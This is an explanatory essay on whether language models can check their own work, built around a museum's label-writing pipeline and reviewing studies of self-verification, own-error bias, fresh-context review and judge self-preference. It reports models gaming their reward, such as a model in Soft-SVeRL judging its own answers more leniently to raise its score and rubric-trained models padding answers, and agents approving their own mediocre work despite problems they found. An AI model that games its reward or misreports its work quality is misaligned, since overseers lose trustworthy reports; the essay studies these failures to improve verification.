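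A text can be poor even when the verifier correctly finds that it meets every rubric item. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical and science questions, rewarding it for each rubric item it met. Even with the stronger verifier, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), similar training raised coverage by 5 points, lowered appropriateness by 28 and made the answers four times as long. Training creates much more pressure to satisfy a rubric than a single check does, but a pipeline that rewrites a label until it passes creates some of the same pressure. If the rubric only rewards mentioning things, nothing in it discourages the generator from adding more.

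True claims can also combine into a false account. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a model retell summaries of books and television episodes with the events in the wrong order. In one original summary, Mike is violent before Amy leaves him and goes out with John. In the false version, the outing comes first and seems to provoke the violence. When GPT-4o mini checked atomic facts one at a time, it distinguished faithful summaries from false ones no better than chance, scoring 50 on a scale where 100 is perfect. It scored 64 when it judged each text as a whole.

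The museum's label has a small error of this kind. If the split had dropped the word "later", the purchase and the repair would both have passed, even though the label puts them in the wrong order. Zheng and colleagues propose checking the order of events as well as the facts, which improved on the other claim-splitting methods by more than 8 points. For the museum, that means also checking whether the label as a whole puts the events in the same order as the entry.

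## Letting a model check its own answers

Once the museum has its list of checks, the easiest verifier to set up is the model that wrote the label. Its verdict is informative only if T is higher than F on candidates it wrote itself. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because a model tends to write the answers it rates as most probable, including the wrong ones.

### A test on medical images

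In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six small open vision-language models, which take an image along with text, on five sets of questions about medical images. The models have roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, and three specialise in medicine. Each model answered the questions, then received the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh context and had to reply "correct" or "incorrect" with a short explanation. A text model determined which answers were right by comparing them with the datasets' reference answers, and a human expert agreed with it on 98 of 100 sampled cases.

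On average, the verifiers accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers, with individual models ranging from 46% to 92%. The paper's balanced accuracy of about 55% implies that they accepted about 81% of the correct answers, so T was only about 10 points higher than F. In one of the paper's samples, the models answered about 41% of the questions correctly. At that accuracy, the acceptance formula predicts that 44% of the accepted answers would be correct, a gain of 3 points.

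Answers about medical images seem unusually hard to check. In a smaller comparison, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. The 71% figure therefore applies to small models checking specialist images, and a pipeline that checks text could do much better.

### The own-error effect

A high F may mean only that a verifier accepts nearly everything. To find out whether authorship matters, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge all of them without being told which model had written which. Since all the answers were wrong, every acceptance was a mistake. The team then fitted a statistical model that adjusts for how lenient each verifier is overall and how plausible each generator's errors are to verifiers in general. The remaining difference is the own-error effect,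 a verifier's extra tendency to accept a wrong answer because it produced that answer itself.

All six verifiers showed the effect, which the paper reports as an odds ratio. If a verifier accepts half of other models' errors, the odds that it accepts one are 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 2.32 raises those odds to 2.32 to 1 for its own errors, so it accepts 70% of them. The last two columns of the table use each ratio to calculate the share of its own errors a verifier would accept if it accepted 20% or 50% of other models' errors.

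| Verifier | Odds ratio | Own errors accepted, if 20% of others' | Own errors accepted, if 50% of others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 37% | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 37% | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 44% | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 52% | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 57% | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 68% | 90% |

These conversions describe a single typical error. The average gap over a real mix of errors is smaller, because some errors are so obvious or so well hidden that it makes little difference which model wrote them. In a follow-up test with 1,200 answers, half of them correct, the models accepted their own wrong answers about 18 percentage points more often than they accepted other models' wrong answers.

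The follow-up tested whether the models simply favour their own answers, right or wrong. They largely do, since they also accepted their own correct answers about 10 points more often than other models' correct answers. The remaining 7 points are fairly weak evidence of an effect specific to errors, because verifiers accept most correct answers anyway, which leaves less room for favouritism to show. When the team used odds ratios, which allow for this, the difference was not statistically significant for any single model. Whatever the reason, a museum that uses one model for both jobs still gets the higher F.

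### Why a second look repeats the mistake

Hiding the proposed answer, in case seeing it sways the verifier, did not help when Jin and colleagues tested this on answers they knew to be wrong. They had the model solve each problem again and compared the results. The new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases, and was correct in only about 8%. A verifier that works this way accepted about 90% of wrong answers, which is worse than simply asking for a verdict. The second call runs the same trained model on the same problem, so it mostly makes the same mistake.

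Another possible explanation is that the verifier ignores the image. To test this, the team replaced each image with the most similar one from the same dataset, which may sometimes have shown the same medical finding, and repeated the check. The verifiers still accepted 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70% of the correct ones. Some verdicts changed, so the image had some effect, but they changed at nearly the same rate for wrong and correct answers. Marking the relevant region of the image did not reliably help either.

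Giving the models a fact that settled the question did help. The researchers used 40 images, each with a box marking some feature, and asked whether the centre of the box was left or right of the middle of the image, or above or below it. With no extra information, the models reached the right verdict in 48% of attempts. This rose to 57% when the prompt included the coordinate that answers the question. Including the other coordinate, which was accurate but irrelevant, brought no improvement. Even 57% is low given that the prompt practically contained the answer, so poor image recognition can't be the only problem with models this small.

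### Contrast, Measure, Bind

Jin and colleagues built a fix called MirageCheck, which rechecks answers a model has accepted. Suppose a model answers that a shadow on an X-ray is in the left lung, then accepts its own answer. MirageCheck rechecks that answer in three stages, each using the same model in a fresh context.

In the contrast step, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and says "right lung." Another call then receives both answers but not the image, and turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as "On which side of the chest is the shadow?"

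**Measure.** A new call receives the image and the neutral question, but neither answer. It records what the image shows.

In the **bind** step, a final call receives that record and the two answers in random order, with no sign of which came first. It chooses the answer that the record supports, and the pipeline keeps the acceptance only if that is the original answer.

The rival answer determines what to look for, but it doesn't count as a vote against the original. The model must also commit to an observation before it can see which answer that observation supports. F rose by 3 points when the Measure call could see the two answers.

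MirageCheck reduced the average share of wrong answers accepted (F) from 71.0% to 44.8%. (Another table in the paper, averaged by dataset, gives a final figure of 39.5%.) The best alternative, in which the model describes the image before it sees the answer, reduced F to 59.4%. MirageCheck also lowered the share of correct answers accepted (T) from about 81% to 64%. If 41% of answers were correct before checking, about half of the accepted answers would be correct with MirageCheck, a gain of 9 points compared with 3 without it, but the filter would discard more than a third of the correct answers.

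Greater strictness alone doesn't explain the improvement. On one dataset, withdrawing the same number of acceptances at random lowered balanced accuracy by one point, whereas MirageCheck raised it by 8. The extra calls don't explain it either. MirageCheck needs about nine calls per answer, but in a test on two datasets, a majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts still accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck. However, on MedXpert-QA, where ordinary verification was already close to guessing, MirageCheck didn't improve balanced accuracy.

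False acceptances do more damage when a pipeline feeds verdicts back to the generator. The team ran a five-round loop in which the generator saw each verdict and its explanation before answering again. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the answers that started wrong were still wrong at the end and had been accepted, while fewer than 6% ended up correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Using MirageCheck as the verifier prevented this loss, but accuracy finished at 41.3%, too small a gain to make the loop worth running.

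### Self-checks on text

Mathematics and code should suit self-checking better, because a model can work through each step again. In *SIEVE*, Kim tested six models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma4 families, with 2 to 31 billion parameters, on school-level maths word problems and short programming tasks. A simple self-check did not improve any model's accuracy on the maths problems. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, lost 15.5 points, presumably because it replaced correct answers with wrong ones. The other models' losses and the Gemma models' apparent gains on programming were small enough to be chance. This is good evidence that a self-check can harm a small model, but weaker evidence about the larger ones, which may have made too few mistakes on easy problems for a check to matter.

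Kim also tried a stronger outside verifier, Gemini 3 Flash, which accepted up to 89.5% of the Gemma models' wrong answers. A high F can therefore occur without any own-error effect. Measuring that effect requires a design like the one in *Verification Mirage*, in which every verifier judges every generator's answers.

A verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" also does not show how close the decision was. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small models (about 1 to 8 billion parameters) answer multiple-choice questions. Each model then judged whether its chosen answer was true, and Phalod recorded the probability the model gave to the word "True". A pipeline can use this probability to decide which answers to keep and which to send to a person.

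The self-check requires an extra call, so it has to separate correct answers from wrong ones better than the probability the model originally gave its answer, which requires no extra call. Phalod compared the two by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. On difficult school science questions, the self-check raised this for Qwen-7B from 0.555, barely better than guessing, to 0.886. Two other models also improved substantially, but a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did worse with the self-check.

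On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Qwen-7B rose only from 0.593 to 0.667. The DeepSeek model fell from 0.614 to 0.494, and the smallest model fell to 0.363, which means its self-check tended to score wrong answers above right ones. For another small model, the wording of the check determined whether it helped or hurt. The choice of baseline also mattered, because summing the log-probabilities of an answer's words, instead of averaging them, often gave a better signal than the self-check on these questions.

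The difference between the two sets of questions makes sense because a model that makes a reasoning error may reason correctly the second time, but a model that has learned a misconception will have it in both calls. Phalod suggests something similar, although two datasets are too few to establish it. This explanation also fits Song and colleagues' results on trivia questions.

Newer and more capable models also have difficulty judging their own work. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash attempt 86 competition maths problems eight times each and choose the best of their own attempts. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer on 54.7% of the problems but chose a correct one on only 41.9%. By the paper's measure, it captured 36% of the improvement possible with perfect selection. If that measure starts from the accuracy of a single attempt, one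 attempt was right about 35% of the time, and self-selection added 7 of a possible 20 points. The gap between self-selection and perfect selection was larger for the stronger generator, but two models are weak evidence for the paper's claim that the gap widens with capability.

### Applying a concept the same way twice

Self-checking also assumes that a model uses the same standard when it writes and when it checks. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested this assumption using 491 concepts and ten leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, from five companies. In each test, a model produces something with a given property and then answers a related question about it. For example, it rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, and then answers the rewritten question.

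Consistency varied widely between models and tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when they judged a valid example they had given, but 0.60 when they judged a list of examples. In one case, a Gemini 2.5 model described the six-yard line in a football stadium, listed its attributes, and then denied that the line had all of them. When a model contradicts itself like this, its rejection of an answer may be only weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

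Consistency does not make a model reliable, however. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency scores with how often each model repeated a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, though, knowing which concepts it applied consistently did not help predict where it would go wrong. The comparison covered only ten models, and the result depended heavily on one of the twelve tests, in which a model judges an answer with incomplete reasoning.

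Another, simpler explanation is that the consistent reply in many of the tests is "yes", so a model that approves of everything looks consistent. The paper acknowledges that it can't fully separate the two explanations. High agreement between a candidate verifier's writing and its checking could therefore be a sign of a high F.

### Training a model to verify its own work

The models in the experiments above had no special training in checking their own answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this using maths problems with known answers. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program labels each one right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the known one. The model then reads one of its own solutions and judges whether it is right, earning a reward if its verdict matches the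 label.

The researchers kept equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in each batch so that a model could not get most of the reward by accepting every solution. They also dropped problems on which all eight solutions were wrong, because these were too hard to teach the model much.

The team trained three Qwen2.5 models this way and, for comparison, trained the same models only to solve problems. All the models then judged solutions written by a different model.

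| Model size | Right verdicts before training | After training to solve | After training to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 46% | 46% | 62% |
| 3 billion | 60% | 55% | 66% |
| 7 billion | 64% | 69% | 70% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to verify answers, but their results support this only for the two smaller models. The largest learned almost as much about verifying from being trained to solve as from being trained to verify. More surprisingly, models trained only to verify solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and the largest of them needed only about a quarter as much text to do so.

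Using the verdicts improved accuracy only slightly. When the smallest model used its own verdicts to weight a vote among its solutions, accuracy rose by 1.2 and 1.4 points on two sets of problems and not at all on a third. On a fourth, it rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, which is one extra problem out of 30. Before the verification training, the same procedure had made little difference or lowered accuracy.

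A model that can't find the flaw in its own solution can often find it when it is also given a reference solution, because it then only has to compare the two. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) had Qwen3-8B write critiques with the reference in view, and trained the same model to produce similar critiques without it. These critiques are a richer training signal than a label of "wrong", which doesn't show where the error is. The training also rewarded correct verdicts.

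The trained verifier was tested in a loop that lets the generator revise rejected solutions over 20 rounds. On maths problems that the model rarely solved in one attempt, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On the hardest science questions, it was 21.0% with the trained verifier, 2.1% with the untrained one and 1.5% with no verifier. Part of the gain came from more useful critiques, but the verdicts also improved. When the two verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, the trained one's acceptances were three to five times as likely to be correct. Training the verifier on the labels alone improved the loop's results only slightly.

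Proofs are harder to label because there is no final number to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that when their generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if a separate verifier easily found flaws. They trained that verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and rewarded it for scores close to the experts'. Because a verifier could still give the right score while inventing the flaws, they trained a further model to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score.

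The generator then had to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work. Its reward, for a response in the required format, was

0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The quality term is high only if the generator's score for its proof is close to the verifier's and the flaws the generator reports are real. If the generator gives a worthless proof full marks, it receives no reward. If it accurately reports the flaws in that proof, it receives up to 0.24. A correct proof that the generator also scores as correct receives up to 1.

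The finished model acted as both generator and verifier. With a large amount of computing, it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs. It is unclear how much the self-assessment reward contributed. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely copied the reward design for a 550-billion-parameter NVIDIA model but left out the self-assessment reward. Their system still reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 Olympiad, with 30 points out of 42.

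All these methods depend on labels, reference solutions or expert scores from outside the model. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) instead rewarded a model according to its own verdicts on its answers. Because the same parameters produce the answers and the verdicts, the model can increase its reward by writing better answers or by judging them more leniently. Over 400 training steps, its accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward it gave itself rose. Stable training required labelled examples and a penalty for accepting too much.

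### Where self-checking has worked

Some of the success with proofs comes from strictness. Moshkov and colleagues measured this on 300 mostly difficult proofs that their system had produced. They treated a proof as correct if a jury of three models from other companies gave it full marks. Their verifiers included the general model they started from, one with further training in writing proofs, and one trained on examples of both writing and checking proofs. Each gave eight verdicts per proof.

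| Verifier | Verdicts needed to accept | Correct proofs accepted (T) | Wrong proofs accepted (F) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 8 of 8 | 77.2% | 31.6% | 73% |
| Trained to write proofs | 8 of 8 | 35.8% | 12.4% | 62% |
| Trained to write and check proofs | 8 of 8 | 30.9% | 4.5% | 63% |
| Both trained models | 16 of 16 | 18.7% | 1.1% | 59% |
| Both trained models | 12 of 16 | 69.1% | 25.4% | 72% |

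The trained models accepted far fewer wrong proofs, but also far fewer correct ones. When the two were combined under a looser acceptance rule, they did about as well as the general model, which suggests that training mostly made them stricter. The strictness was still useful to the team, because the general model accepted almost a third of the wrong proofs even when its votes had to be unanimous.

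A very strict verifier suits a search for a proof. If it rejects a correct proof, the system keeps that proof in a pool and can still improve or submit it, but accepting a wrong proof ends the search. Shao and colleagues went further and required 64 favourable verdicts out of 64. The museum could not run its filter this way, because at a T of 18.7% it would discard about four out of five good labels.

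Repeated verdicts also can't remove a shared error, one that the generator makes and the verifier misses more often than would happen by chance. Of the 25 proofs that the NVIDIA system accepted in this test, 23 were correct, one had a minor gap, and one was wrong. All three versions of the model had given the wrong proof full marks eight times out of eight, even though there is an explicit counterexample to its result. At the Olympiad itself, the system's verifiers gave too much credit to its proofs for two problems. The jury of other companies' models did the same, so that error was not specific to one family.

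Self-checking has also worked without training when the check was a different task from finding the answer. *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022) took a model's answer to a word problem, hid one of the numbers in the question and had the model work backwards to recover it. A wrong answer will usually lead to the wrong number. This improved the results of an early OpenAI model by an average of 2.3%. It suited arithmetic better than other kinds of reasoning, where there may be no exact number to recover. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) found untrained self-verification effective when a model generated and checked very many answers. Comparing the answers directly with one another helped, and MirageCheck also uses such comparisons to identify what to look for.

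For the museum's bowl, that suggests giving a fresh call only the entry and asking what happened to the bowl in 1911, then having another call compare the answer with the label. Nobody has measured this on museum labels, but it should be easier than reading an X-ray because the entry states the answer in words. It would not help with the claim that the ship was copied from a Chinese dish if the model had to judge that from memory. The entry doesn't mention the dish, and a model that has learned a false story about Delft pottery would probably accept the same story on the label.

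## Choosing what the verifier gets to see

The museum can change what its verifier sees without changing the model. Suppose the generator wrote the bowl's label at the end of a long conversation in which a curator explained the house style, asked for the bowl's material and rejected two drafts. The generator's notes from early in that conversation give the date as 1911. The museum can set up the check in four ways, listed here from most context to least.

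| What the verifier sees | What it no longer sees | What this can cost |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | Nothing | The notes and drafts may sway the verdict |
| The task, the entry and the label, in a new call | The notes, the drafts and any sign that the same model wrote the label | It misses requirements that came up only in the conversation |
| The label alone | The task and the entry as well | It can't compare the label with the entry or tell what the label should contain |
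| A question and the entry, but not the label | The label itself | Another call must compare the answer with the label, and anything the questions leave out goes unchecked |

Leaving out the conversation could help for three reasons. The verifier can't anchor on the notes (stay close to an answer only because it came first), it is no longer in the role of the label's author, and it has much less to read. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) puts a typical working session at more than 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a fresh review at about 5,000, and cites research in which 18 models performed worse as their input grew. Song did not measure how much input length affects a reviewer's performance.

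### Checking in the same conversation

Asking a model to check its work with a follow-up question in the same conversation is easy to set up and takes little extra compute, because the system can reuse its processing of the earlier text. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less accurate this makes the check. Models wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software problems and scored each patch for correctness, and the software's own tests showed which patches worked. When GPT-5 scored its patches in a new call, a random working patch had a 99% chance of outscoring a random failing one. This fell to 92% when it scored the patch in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and scored the patch in one response.

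The 99% figure is far above most of the self-checking results in the previous section, probably in large part because of this set of patches. The drop is more informative. Scores rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so raising the pass mark would not fully correct the problem. When Claude Sonnet 4 scored GPT-5's patches, presenting them as its own earlier work left the figure at 99%. A designer who tests a same-conversation check on another model's work could therefore miss the problem.

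Where the patch appears seems to matter more than what the prompt says about its author. In a related test on insecure patches, Khullar and colleagues used new calls that attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The average ratings usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

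Seeing even one earlier answer can bias a model toward it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, gave it advice supposedly from another model, and let it answer again. The model changed 32.5% of its answers when its first answer was hidden, but only 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice was blank, it never changed a visible answer. The difference between the hidden and visible conditions disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model.

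One variation is close to the museum's situation. The researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that the model could look up the right answer. It still changed only 17.2% of its answers when the first one was visible, compared with 33.2% when it was hidden. A verifier that sees its earlier answer may therefore keep it even when it also has the catalogue entry. These figures count all changes, not only corrections, so they don't measure how many errors the model would have fixed.

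### The same error in two places

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated the effect of whose turn contains an error from the difficulty of the error. A chat model receives a conversation as alternating turns, and a developer can write text into the model's turn as if the model had produced it. Tsui put the same error in either the model's turn or the user's and counted how often the model then reached the right answer. In one example, the error was the claim that 1 + 1 = 3. The model ended its reply when the error was in its own turn, but explained that the answer is 2 when the error was in the user's turn.

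Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 65.2% of the time when the error was in the user's turn but only 1.9% when it was in its own, a relative drop, or blind spot, of 97%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through the problem at length. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

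The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models. In the last row, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error.

| Position of the error | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

That one word reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The models were evidently able to fix most of these errors but did not do so without it.

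Tsui traces this to training data, using counts of words such as "Wait", "But" and "However" that often introduce a correction. The median example contained none of these words in five ordinary collections of training examples, but 30 and 170 in two large collections of text written by reasoning models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though almost none of the examples were about maths. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot.

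The model's internal activity also differs between the two placements. Tsui averaged this difference over many problems and subtracted it from Llama-3.1-8B's activity while the model was processing an error in its own turn. Accuracy on school maths rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while subtracting a random pattern of the same size had no effect. The model's internal representation of whose turn it is therefore affects whether it corrects an error.

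The 64.5% figure probably overstates the problem for a verify step, because Tsui never asked the models to check anything. When the error was in the model's own turn, the model only had to continue or stop. When the error was in the user's turn, the model had to begin a new reply, which may itself prompt a reassessment, and Tsui notes that the design cannot separate the two effects. An instruction to look for mistakes might have much of the effect that "Wait" had. Khullar and colleagues did give their models such an instruction, so the drop they found, from 99% to about 90%, is a better guide.

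A bigger limitation is that the models had not made these errors themselves. Tsui also collected natural errors from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and showed each model its own errors in the user's turn. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Qwen2.5-7B had recovered from almost 90% of the seeded school-maths errors presented the same way, but it recovered from 6.4% of its own errors on a harder set of maths problems, and from 12.5% after Tsui removed the hardest ones.

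Part of that gap is due to selection, since a model's natural errors occur on problems it finds hard. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors each model had the knowledge to catch. A verifier might also do better than these models, because it only has to reject a wrong answer, while they had to correct it. But if a fresh context led the museum's verifier to reject only one in ten of the wrong labels it would otherwise accept, and no correct ones, the accuracy of the accepted labels would rise from 70% to 72%.

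### A fresh session and a second look

Song compared several of the options on longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks, all in Korean. Each contained five seeded errors, 150 in all. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions. In the table, precision is the share of reported problems that matched a seeded error, recall is the share of seeded errors that the reviewer found, and F1 combines the two.

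| What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work alone, in a fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| The full conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| The work and the original request, in a fresh session | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| The full conversation and a first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows is robust (p = 0.004). A second review works better in a fresh session than in the session that already contains the first. The fresh session's small lead over a single same-session review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26), and its lead over the reviewer that also saw the request is uncertain (p = 0.057).

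The first version of the paper made stronger claims, reporting a clear advantage over all three alternatives and the same ranking in every run. Song later re-examined the records and found that the fresh session had come first in only one of the three runs. Song also excluded one run of the single same-session review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files, so they may not have been the model's own output. With that run included, all three advantages would still have been statistically significant.

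The surviving result has weaknesses too. The model wrote its same-session reviews in Korean and its fresh reviews in English, which may have affected their quality. It may also have affected the scoring, because the program matched findings to the seeded errors by comparing their wording with Korean descriptions. Claude had also put the errors in on purpose, so the experiment can't show whether a fresh session helps a model see mistakes it made without noticing.

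### Requirements the verifier can't guess

Song's fresh reviewers found fewer of the seeded omissions when they were shown the original request (13%) than when they weren't (19%). That is weak evidence for hiding the request, given the uncertainty in the overall comparison. Song's example errors are also ones a reviewer can spot without the request, such as a function for counting working days that includes Saturdays. But a verifier that hasn't been shown the curator's request for the bowl's material has no particular basis for flagging a label that omits it.

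Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a case of this kind in a March 2026 engineering post. One agent expanded a one-line request for music-production software into a full specification, a second, the generator, built the program, and a third, the evaluator, used it and reported problems. The evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. It counted both as failures because the specification called for these features. In an earlier version of the system, the generator and evaluator agreed before each stage on what would count as finished, and one stage had 27 criteria.

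Rajasekaran reports that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre. Moving the judgement to a separate agent did not remove this leniency. Early evaluators found real problems, then decided they were not serious and approved the work. But making the separate evaluator stricter proved far easier than making the generator critical of its own work. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong and revised its instructions.

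The full system cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent when both built a game-making program, but only the full system produced a playable game. It added a planner, a specification and a separate evaluator all at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran found the evaluator unnecessary for tasks the generator could already do reliably, but still useful for harder ones.

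Cognition (2026), the company behind the coding agent Devin, also has a separate agent review Devin's code. According to ZenML's summary of the company's post, the reviewer catches an average of two bugs per submitted change, about 58% of which are severe. This suggests that a separate review is worthwhile, but it doesn't show that a check in the original conversation would have missed those bugs.

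### Answering questions without seeing the draft

The verifier can also work without seeing the candidate. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the draft's claims, answers them and then revises the draft. In one example, the researchers asked ChatGPT for politicians born in New York, and its list included Hillary Clinton. When asked where Clinton was born, it correctly answered Chicago, and the revised list left her out.

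The researchers compared several ways of answering the questions. In the joint version, the model writes both the questions and the answers in one call, with the draft in view. The two-step version answers the questions in a new call that contains only the questions. The factored version answers each question in its own call, again without the draft. The factor+revise version adds another call for each question to compare the answer with the draft.

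They tested the method on biographies written by Llama 65B, using FActScore, the share of facts that a source supports.

| Version | Supported facts | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Factor+revise | 71.4% | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft from the model while it answered the questions improved the score by about 3 points over the joint version. Adding the explicit comparison, which requires the draft, improved it by almost 8 more. Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of what the full method removed. Supported facts per biography fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8, while unsupported ones fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

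The trade-off was less favourable when the model had to list people with a given profession who were born in a given city. The two-step version reduced wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but also reduced correct names from 0.59 to 0.38. If the revision only removed names, it acted as a filter that accepted about 64% of correct names (T) and 23% of wrong ones (F). The share of names that were correct rose from 17% to 36% with the two-step version and to 29% with the joint version.

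Some of this improvement comes from asking easier questions rather than from hiding the draft. Only about 17% of the names in the original lists were correct, but the model answered about 70% of the checking questions correctly. Recalling where a named person was born is easier than thinking of people born in a particular city. This may also be why the method did better than the second attempts in *Verification Mirage*, where the model answered the same medical question again.

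A yes-or-no question can reveal the hidden claim to the verifier. Asking "Did the potter make the bowl in 1911?" instead of "When did the potter make the bowl?" gives the verifier the label's answer. On a harder set of 55 list questions, the factored version reached a precision of 22% with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. In the joint version, where the draft was visible anyway, precision was 15% with either type of question. Dhuliawala and colleagues also noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with claims put to it as yes-or-no questions, whether or not they were true.

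These numbers come from a 2023 model and can't be used to predict how much a current model would gain. The design is still used, however. MirageCheck's Measure call, for example, also works without seeing the proposed answers. *Chain-of-Verification* relied entirely on what the model already knew, but suggests that the method would likely work better with a search tool. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same criticism for specialised fields such as engineering, where a model with outdated or missing knowledge may confirm its own mistake.

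### Which errors a fresh context removes

Whether a new call will correct the museum's date depends on how the error arose. The generator may have written 1911 because the year was in its early notes and it never went back to the entry. A new call without the notes has a good chance of catching that. The same applies to an invented detail that the model repeats only because it was in an earlier draft, and to an instruction that the model lost track of in a long conversation, if the new call includes it.

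But removing the conversation doesn't help if the model misreads the entry the same way every time or has learned a false story about Delft pottery. An open question may avoid the misreading, and requiring the entry to support every claim should expose the false story. Rajasekaran found that a fresh context also doesn't make a lenient verifier strict.

The museum therefore needs two kinds of call. One should receive the task, the entry and the label, so that it can check for omissions and judge the label as a whole. The others should each receive the entry and an open question about one claim, and a final call can compare their answers with the label. None of them needs the conversation, but someone must first copy the curator's request for the material into the written task. Otherwise the calls will have less information about what the museum wants than the generator had.

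## Self-preference when a model compares its own work with others'

So far the museum's verifier has examined one label at a time. Suppose the museum now asks two models, A and B, to write a label for the bowl and has model A choose the better one. A judge shows self-preference when it rates its own output higher than the quality warrants. If model A writes better labels than model B, it should choose its own more often, so doing so is not in itself self-preference.

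### Separating bias from quality

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared each judge's choices with those of three other models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which they call gold judges. Their DBG score is

(share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its own answer) − (share in which the gold judges prefer that answer)

In the table, four judges compare their own answers to 500 general requests with answers from the same rival, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

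| Judge | Judge prefers its own answer | Gold judges prefer that answer | DBG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | +0.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.8% | 60.2% | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |

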